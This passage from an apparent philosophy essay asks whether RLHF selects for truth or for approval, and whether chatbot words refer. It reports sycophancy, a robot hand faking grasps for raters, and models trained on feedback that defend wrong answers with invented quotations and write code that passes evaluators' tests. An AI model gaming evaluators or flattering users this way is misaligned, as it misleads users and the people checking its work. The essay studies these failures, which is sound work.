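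Cojocariu agrees that adding a camera isn't enough, but for a different reason. Cojocariu thinks an animal builds up its contact with the world through a series of encounters, each of which happens from a particular position and matters to the animal. A network that processes huge batches of recordings in parallel has no such encounters, whatever the recordings contain. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the order and feeling of the encounters don't matter if training selects the right states.

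Their own standard may still exclude part of what these robots learn. Some of the training data consists of recorded movements, and training a model to copy them rewards it for moving as the demonstrator did, much as pre-training rewards a model for writing as people wrote. If the demonstrator spilled the drink, copying the spill would count as success. A robot that learned from the results of its own attempts would be a better example, because its success would depend on whether the cup reached the table. A chatbot's wrong answer about Poland counts as a failure in training only if someone notices the error.

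## Whether human feedback selects for truth or for approval

The strongest objection to the argument from post-training is that raters reward what they believe. A rater who prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia does so because she thinks Canberra is the capital, and she would have rewarded "Sydney" if she had believed that instead. Feedback may therefore give a model's states the function of producing answers that seem true to raters, in which case the model would be right about Canberra only as a side effect.

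Such states would still have a function, and they could still go wrong, but only by failing to convince. A chatbot that told a convincing falsehood would be doing what its training had shaped it to do.

Approval is also broader than belief. Raters may prefer an answer because it convinces them, or because it is long or polite or agrees with their politics. These two kinds of approval don't always go together. An unwelcome medical opinion can convince someone without pleasing them, and people sometimes enjoy compliments they don't believe. The evidence on chatbots covers both kinds.

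### What feeds the frog

According to Williams, the frog's task is to catch flies, because catching them is why its snapping persisted. The frog snaps in response to how a speck looks, but whether it benefits depends on what the speck is.

When a human rates answers, whether an answer is true affects its reward only by affecting the rater's judgment. She gives the full reward to a false answer that looks true to her and none to a true answer that doesn't. Apparent truth therefore seems to play the role in RLHF that nourishment plays for the frog.

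Williams's argument relies on a longer causal chain. Raters usually believe that Canberra is the capital because it is, so the truth helps to cause the reward by way of the rater. The rater's opinion is a nearer cause, but that alone doesn't rule out the truth, since the opinion isn't the nearest cause either. The reward model turns opinions into a number, and once the number is fixed, the rater's opinion makes no further difference. If only the nearest cause counted, the language model's function would be to get high numbers, and the frog's would be to get nutrients into its blood. A better way to choose between truth and apparent truth is to ask which one explains the whole pattern of rewards, including cases where the two differ.

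Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a case where raters approved of behavior that failed at the task. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the raters saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. Training kept this movement because of how it looked to the raters, and actual grasping played no part.

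### Questions that raters can and can't check

Human feedback on chatbots usually favours true answers on some questions but not on others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one. On questions they can check, such as whether a summary fits the text in front of them, they prefer the true answer 80 per cent of the time. On questions they can't check, such as the side effects of a rare drug, they prefer it only 40 per cent of the time, because the false answer tends to sound better.

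If raters choose the true answer with probability p, the preference formula gives a reward gap of

r(true) − r(false) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The difference in reward between the true answer and the false one is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, for the checkable questions and ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, for the uncheckable ones. A reward for looking true to the rater explains both results, while a reward for being true explains only the first, because the true answer gets a lower reward on the uncheckable questions.

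Training then exaggerates the raters' preferences. In the model that best balances reward against drift, the odds of one answer over the other are the earlier odds multiplied by e^(reward gap/β). If β is 0.5 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds of the true answer rise to 16 to 1 on checkable questions, a probability of 94 per cent. On uncheckable questions they fall to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent, although the raters chose the true answer 40 per cent of the time.

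Averaging over all the questions would hide this. If half of the questions are of each kind, the average gap is about 0.49 in favour of the truth, so a researcher who pooled the data would correctly report that raters reward true answers. But compared with a model that always gives the false answer, a model that always gives the true answer earns 0.49 more per question, while a model that gives whichever answer looks true earns 0.69 more.

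Defenders of the argument can reply that answers to checkable questions are still rewarded because they are true, so states that matter only for those questions could have the function of fitting the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière already limit their claim to subjects where training emphasised accuracy. Given the example, the claim must also be limited to subjects where raters can recognise an accurate answer.

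### Early results

The first large test of human feedback on a chatbot fits both the hypothesis that feedback selects for truth and the hypothesis that it selects for approval. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the rater can check the answer against a source text. On TruthfulQA, where the questions invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement "small but significant", though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Much of the feedback also had little to do with facts. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of customers' use of the models, while question answering and classification made up about 18 per cent.

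Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for cases where the truth and the user's opinion conflict. All five models they tested (two Claude models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) showed sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user or rater wants to hear. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

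To find out whether human preferences encourage this, they took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label each pair of responses for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win, and no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points. As in the invented example, the fact that truthful responses did better on average doesn't show that raters were responding to truth.

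Sharma and colleagues therefore also compared truthful and sycophantic responses directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic response to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic response 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also favoured the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging somebody else's conversation, so flattery can't easily explain their choices. They had no internet access, and some of them probably found the falsehood convincing.

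In another of their experiments, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each prompt, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was still sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent when an ideal judge that always favours truth made the choice. The preference model therefore selected for something other than truth, though the responses were less sycophantic than they would have been without any selection.

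Full training of Claude 2 with the preference model also had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage. Pre-training and fine-tuning on examples had probably contributed to this, so feedback may have maintained some of the sycophancy rather than created it.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after training on human feedback, using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering to judge the answers, with three minutes for each question, and 10 programming students to judge the programs,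 with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. In the table, "wrong outputs approved" covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

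| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the reading task, they learned to defend wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and to stop contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. In programming, they learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

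The programming task also showed that looking right predicted evaluators' approval better than being right did. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests, a crude measure of looking right, and 0.49 with whether it passed all the tests. The first correlation was nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts on the same program.

The models were small, with seven billion weights, and the time limits made checking hard. Raters with a day for each program would catch more mistakes, and the programming reward was weak by design. But raters are often in a hurry, and Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. On questions that are hard to check, the results are what we would expect if training selected for answers that seem true.

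### Newer measurements

Recent data give less support to the broader claim that raters simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (October 2026) pointed out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that many measurements of sycophancy count all agreement as a fault, though a model should agree with a user who is right. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each response supported it. On examples that people had also labelled, the model's judgements matched the human majority about 92 per cent of the time.

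They applied this to three collections of human preferences. The gap in the table is how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
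| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters leaned towards the more agreeable one, often where agreement was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, while raters in Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred disagreement. So what feedback rewards depends on who gives it and what they are asked to do. This weakens the claim that feedback teaches flattery in general, but it doesn't establish that feedback rewards truth, since a convincing falsehood wouldn't count as agreement if the user had no opinion on the subject.

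Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that raters could reward agreement for a good reason, because most users' claims are valid, and still teach the model to agree in general. Agreement would then usually accompany truth, as the dark speck usually accompanies food for the frog. But the model would also be rewarded for agreeing when the user is wrong, whereas the frog gets no food from a pellet.

Some of the pressure to agree also comes from sources other than human feedback. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, with no further training. Anyone who attributes all sycophancy to raters has to explain why the profile has this effect.

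Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied a situation in which honesty and kindness conflict. Someone has baked a bad cake and asks a friend what it tasted like. Psychologists had already modelled how people choose their words here, by giving each possible remark a total utility:

U = ω₁ × informativeness + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation.

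The weights ω represent how much the speaker cares about each goal. Self-presentation is the goal of seeming like a certain kind of speaker, such as a tactful one. People who want to be both informative and kind tend to say that a one-star cake was "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues gave language models such choices and estimated the weights that best fit the models' answers.

They then trained two models on two feedback datasets, with two algorithms each, and repeated the measurement during training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or algorithm, which they attribute partly to pre-training data. If they are right, feedback explains less of a model's balance between truth and tact than either side has assumed. But both starting models had already been through some post-training, so earlier feedback may account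 for part of the difference.

### Fallible teachers, wasps and hoverflies

Human learners depend on fallible judges too. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and marks a child's answer of "Sydney" correct. The child's belief is still false, because it is about Australia and not about what the teacher accepts. Perhaps a model's states can likewise be about the world even though its raters are unreliable.

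The comparison with a child whose teacher marks her answers is weaker than it looks. The child could already think about cities before the teacher marked anything, and she may later visit Canberra or read about it, so her thoughts are about the world for reasons other than the teacher's tick. In the argument from post-training, the feedback is supposed to supply a connection to the world that the model otherwise lacks. But the comparison still shows that a reward can depend on someone's opinion even when what is learned is not about that opinion.

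The model may also benefit from having hundreds of raters, where a child has one teacher. If the raters make different mistakes, their verdicts mainly have the truth in common, so training on all the verdicts would favour states that track it. This doesn't work for mistakes that most people make. Casper and colleagues note that raters' errors can be correlated, for example when they share a misconception.

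Another reply is that raters reward apparent truth only because it indicates truth. Developers want accurate answers, so they screen raters for competence and tell them to weigh accuracy. If raters' verdicts were unrelated to the facts, developers would look for other raters. On this view, the purpose of human feedback is to select for truth, and the rater's impression is a detector, like the frog's eye.

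Raters may trust a certain kind of answer because such answers are usually true, even though training kept a model's disposition to produce them only because raters trust them. Hoverflies are a similar case. They are harmless insects, and natural selection kept their stripes because they look like a wasp's. Birds avoid the stripes because stripes usually indicate a sting, but that doesn't give a hoverfly's stripes the function of indicating one.

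Whether human feedback trains a model to give true answers or only convincing ones depends on which was easier to learn. If raters can catch any false answer about capital cities, the model can only satisfy them by getting the capitals right. But if they can't tell a good argument from one that relies on an invented quotation, inventing quotations may be easier than arguing well.

The objection is also weaker against a model's internal states than against its whole output. Coelho Mollo and Millière's distinction between proximate and ultimate functions, which they used for Othello-GPT, applies here too. Even if the network's overall task is to win approval, one of its states may still have the function of registering which city is the capital, because registering this correctly is how the network wins approval from people who know the answer.

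Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could match to the right poet, then asked for an analysis of each poem while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the user's mistake, even though they gave the right name when asked who wrote the poem. One explanation is that a state in the network tracks the poem's real author and a separate disposition makes the network go along with the user. The test measured only behaviour, so it can't rule out that the two prompts just trigger different associations. But if that explanation is right, training for approval produced a misleading output without removing the state that tracks the real author.

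### Answer keys, tests and proofs

Developers can try to close the gap between looking right and being right by having a program check answers and give the reward. In an additional experiment on the same tasks, Wen and colleagues rewarded only a correct choice, or a program that passed all its tests. Accuracy now rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved also rose much less than it had under the earlier rewards. Because the algorithm was the same, the difference must come from the reward. The reading model's reward did not depend on how persuasive its arguments were, and they were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "not sure".

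But "correct" in the reading task meant the answer that three to five people had agreed on after reading the passage without a time limit. So the experiment replaced hasty judgements with careful ones recorded in advance. Most answer keys for factual questions also consist of judgements that people recorded in advance. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, the answer "Warsaw" would still earn a reward until someone corrected the key. Flattery and confident prose can't affect scoring against a key, which is a real improvement, but on factual questions like this one the key's authority comes from the people who compiled it.

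Unit tests run the program instead of asking for anyone's opinion, but they try only a limited number of inputs. The programming problems had 34 tests on average. A program might pass all of them but fail on an untested input, and training would reward it as fully as a correct one. Passing the tests would then explain the reward. The two simplest tests caused the same problem, though with 34 tests there are fewer ways to pass without being right.

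With a proof checker, there is almost no gap between passing the check and being right. The checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by permitted rules, without anyone having to read the proof. Apart from bugs in the software, anything that passes is a valid proof, though the formal statement may still fail to capture what the mathematician meant.

This may be the purest selection for truth that a language model can get, but it does little to connect the model to the world. The formula in the prompt and the rules of the system determine whether a proof is valid, just as an Othello transcript determines the position on the board, so a model could succeed by tracking properties of the symbols alone. Mathematical truths also pose a problem for theories that explain content by information. A mathematical truth couldn't have been otherwise, so its entropy is zero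 and a state can't reduce any uncertainty about it. A state can still carry information about whether the formula in a prompt is provable, but only because the formula varies from prompt to prompt.

For questions about the world beyond the text, the nearest equivalent to a proof checker is an outcome that happens whatever anyone believes. A developer could have a model forecast tomorrow's rainfall in Warsaw and base the reward on a rain gauge reading. If the gauge stuck, the model might learn to predict the stuck reading. But a check can select for truth without being infallible, just as the frog's state can be about food even though something could fool its stomach. What the check selects for depends on whether the model was rewarded during training for being right or for exploiting the check's faults.

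Many developers replace the human rater with a language model, called a judge, that scores answers against a list of criteria, so it can reward a bad answer that sounds good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose criteria stressed these values, and found about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than when the criteria played the values down. The effect is modest, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions, but it shows that automatic scoring doesn't by itself make training select for truth instead of approval.

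### Why scoring rewards guessing

Even grading against a perfect answer key can encourage false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave dates in January, June and July, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucination partly to pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

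The other part explains why post-training doesn't get rid of such errors. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Students guess on multiple-choice exams for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave some. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore likely to produce models that guess.

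*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the point to human feedback. Raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can be rewarded more than an admission of ignorance. This fault differs from that of an answer key, which rewards a guess only when it is true, though both can lead a model to give a false birthday. Selection by an answer key can therefore give the states behind a guess the function of fitting the facts, but it doesn't train the model to hold back when the evidence is poor. If the states have that function, a wrong guess is still a misrepresentation, and a high rate of guessing isn't evidence that they lack it.

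*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures how often models guess and penalises wrong answers more than abstentions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that the test has 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering, and that its prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The testing firm's current results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, include a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

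The table combines that page's lowest rates with figures the firm published in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1" (October 2026) and "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index" (November 2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Not stated | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
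| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Leading models released within a few months of each other differ more than tenfold in how often they guess, so training on text and feedback doesn't make guessing unavoidable. The figures don't show which part of each developer's training caused the difference. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B is very small, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero.

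Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, in which each wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest, at 67, and answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it got about 12 per cent wrong. It leads because it knows so much, even though it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. When the test was new, in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

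### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model has to be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points for answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95 per cent likely to be right would gain half a point. The proposal concerns how to score tests, but developers could use the same rule as a reward in training.

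Scoring with confidence thresholds would still depend on an answer key and whoever wrote it, but it would change what the training selects. To score well across many thresholds, a model has to distinguish the questions it is likely to get right from those it isn't. Training would therefore favour a state that registers how likely the model is to be right, in addition to states that register which city is the capital. On a historical theory of function, the model could then be mistaken about its own reliability as well as about Australia. For example, if it answered "Canberra" at a threshold of 0.9 when it had only an even chance of being right, the answer would be true, but the model would have misrepresented its chance of being right.

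## Whether a chatbot's words refer

Better scoring might give some of a model's inner states the function of fitting the facts, but users see only its words, which belong to a language that existed long before the model. "Canberra" on a screen might therefore refer to the city even if nothing inside the model is about Canberra.

Words can have meaning even when no mind was involved in producing them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page of a Shakespeare biography flying into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. The copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make it. But marks don't have meaning just because they are shaped like words. Hilary Putnam described an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look meaningful. If ants happened to trace "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the marks would not refer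 to anyone, even if a passer-by could easily read them. The photocopy is different because it descends from words that a biographer wrote.

A word and the person using it can also refer to different things. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) gives the example of a neighbour who admires a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful". She is referring to the wolfhound, but her word "deerhound" refers to another breed. A chatbot's words could likewise refer to things even if the chatbot itself refers to nothing.

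### Referring to someone you know almost nothing about

According to a view that goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whoever fits the information the speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke argued against this view in the 1970s. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate his point with Luke, a student who learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel actually proved this, but Luke texts a friend that Peano did. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so if a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's information, his text would be a true statement about Gödel. Yet we would all take it as a false statement about Peano.

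In Kripke's alternative, the causal theory of reference, people first give a name to something, as parents name a baby. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and anyone who picks it up in the right way can use it to refer to the same thing. Someone who has overheard talk of Richard Feynman can refer to him even if they can't tell him from another physicist.

Putnam made a similar case for general words. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where people use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Each population's word refers to the liquid on its own planet, even before anyone knows chemistry, when both populations believe the same things about their liquids. Likewise, people who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to elms with "elm", partly because they defer to experts who can.

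Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models, arguing that a system that receives only text may still produce words that refer. Sceptics deny this on the grounds that the form of a text doesn't settle what it is about. Luke couldn't have worked out from his article which man bore the name Peano either, but his word refers to Peano because of the name's history, whether or not he knows that history. The text used to train models has a history of the same kind. Bender and Koller's octopus might then fail to learn what "coconut" means and still send messages that refer to coconuts.

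This doesn't prove that models' words refer. The theory requires a speaker to belong to the community that uses a word, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model does. Perhaps members must also draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but a model can learn those from text. Kripke's own condition, that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from, is harder to meet. He would not meet it if he heard "Napoleon" and decided to give the name to his pet aardvark. The intention needn't be elaborate, since small children use names successfully, but a model may not have even a simple one.

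### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build an argument on this gap:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever or whatever produces them has certain communicative intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

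They begin their defence of premise 1 with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she means the sports equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to fix what "bat" means here, even though the context favours the other reading. What "tall" means often depends on the speaker too, since a boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being.

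Many sentences aren't ambiguous, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves, and a community could have used any of them for anything. A "boot" is part of a car in Britain but footwear in Canada, so someone who says "There is something in the boot" must be following one set of conventions rather than the other. They think an intention determines which set the speaker follows, though it can be implicit. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment, and she intends to talk about the animal in the sense that her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

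To support premise 2, they point out that tokens may not be meaningful units, and that a model receives the same vector for "bat" whether the writer meant the animal or the club. The same network design also works on brain scans and proteins, so they doubt that a model can register that it is dealing with language. They add that developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

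Much of this misdescribes how models work. A model starts with one vector for "bat", but its layers then adjust the vector to fit the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, in which the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Feedback training also rewards something other than predicting the next token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model can consult only memories about sequences of tokens, not memories about places. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which shifting a city's encoded coordinates made models worse at naming its country.

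They could answer that a cluster of vectors is still open to endless interpretations. But so is a pattern of activity in nerve cells, and theories of content try to explain what narrows the choice. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, training for accuracy can give an inner state the function of registering which city is the capital. A model that prints "Canberra" because of such a state would then have something close to an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it. They also require implicit beliefs about what words mean, but Sita's consist in a correspondence between her concepts and her words, and a model might have that too. So premise 2 needs an argument against such theories of content, which facts about tokens don't provide.

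### Training in place of an intention

Premise 1 may also be false. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their names refer anyway. Koch distinguishes picking up a name from using it later. People use familiar names more or less automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker has not decided to use the name differently. But when someone first picks up a name, something must ensure that they will use it as others already do. In people this is an intention, and Koch argues that pre-training can play the same role in a model because it makes the model use words as its training text does. Kripke required the intention to rule out cases like the aardvark, but a model that has no intentions can't decide to rename anything.

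Green objects that models don't use words in "just the same way" as people, since models learn through vectors and a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that the claim was about what developers build models to do, however the models do it. A person who could never apologise or give a warning could still use names. This reply seems right, since the causal theory was designed to allow for speakers who know little about what they name and can do little with it.

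Shared names are more of a problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a name in a model's output refers to whoever is the main source of that name in the training text, a bank's chatbot that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer. But the chatbot presumably got this customer's name from the bank's records or from the customer. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name's reference during a chat, and in this case the name would refer to the customer.

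*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's use of names is connected to human chains of communication, but holds that the model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. It treats the outputs' reference as derivative and ties it to design intention.

### Meaning that belongs to the language

In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, the philosopher Jessica Pepp calls a theory subjectivist if words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, and consumerist if they get it from the language itself. Pepp thinks people's words get meaning from both sources, while a model's words get it only from the language. The difference is important, but it doesn't make the model's kind of meaning an illusion. *Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp 2025) starts from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's criticisms of the older theory of names.

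Emma Borg's work on conventions helps explain how the second kind of meaning could exist without an intention behind each use. Perhaps English words have their meanings only because speakers once intended to convey things with them. Borg has argued that this would explain how a convention begins, but not what is needed to follow it once it exists. For example, people had to decide that red means stop, but a traffic light that turns red at three in the morning means stop without anyone intending anything at that moment.

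This also suggests an answer to the case of Sita and the bat. Her intention overrides the context, but context could still settle the meaning when there is no such intention. If someone in Leeds asks a chatbot where to put a suitcase and it prints "in the boot", the conversation may be enough to select the British meaning. When the conversation isn't enough, the output may have no settled meaning. Green accepts this for a name such as "Aristotle", which might refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate, and observes that people are sometimes ambiguous without realising it.

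Jumbly Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model intentionality. Grindrod's positive theory also relies on the existing language, and it draws on two accounts of how words get their meaning, neither written with chatbots in mind.

The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a community keeps a body of information about each thing it names. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add to the information, while consumers only take it in. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we still refer to him. Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. Evans thought that users of a name must intend to take part in the practice of using it, mainly because several people can share a name. Grindrod therefore has to drop that requirement and rely on something else, such as the rest of the conversation, to determine which person is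 meant.

Grindrod's other source is Ruth Millikan, whose theory of functions explains what words mean as well as what the frog's inner states are about. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and its meaning comes from that history, regardless of what the current speaker has in mind. An ant's trail has no such history. A language model prints "Canberra" because people used the word for the city and the model learned the patterns this left in text. On this view, the selection that gives the word its meaning took place among human speakers, not in the training of the network. Grindrod concedes that the model's place in that history is unusual, because a statistical analysis of past uses replaces a speaker who needs the word for something.

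### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a language model is more like a library, which passes on what people have written, or a librarian, who has thoughts about it. On the first view, which they call bibliotechnism, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in its output must come from human text, as the meaning of an accidental photocopy comes from the original. Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, which seems to be a problem for this view.

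They compare two simple programs to explain how a new sentence could inherit its meaning. One prints words picked at random from human text. Each word is a copy and keeps its reference, but if the words happened to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because it formed by accident. The other takes a sentence and replaces the name in it with another name from the text. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

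They suggest that language models preserve intelligibility. A piece of text is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. A model produces intelligible text or gibberish depending on which it was trained on.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, including the statistics of the text, a model trained on English* would have the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same sentences. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also treat a page of English* the same way as a page of English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. On the causal theory, the two models' sentences would look alike but mean different things because they have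 different histories, as with the word "water" on Earth and Twin Earth.

### Naming something new

Borrowed meaning doesn't seem to explain how a name refers when a model invents it. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and list some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became paranoid, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no chain of earlier uses connects it to him. In a harder case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the parts and uses those names to describe the picture. The training text can't have referred to these parts, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

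If the new names refer, a defender of bibliotechnism must find some other human source for their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four:

- **Feedback training.** They expect that models without it could do these tasks well enough for their words to have an equal claim to meaning.
- **The developers' intentions.** A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading refers to it because the makers intended readings to work that way. But one team might build a model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.
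- **The user's intentions.** A program that generates random prompts could make the same request by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader's interpretation.** If frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat these cases as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, at least in the undemanding sense of interpretationism, which says that a system has such states if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They are also somewhat sympathetic to keeping the library view and denying that the new names refer.

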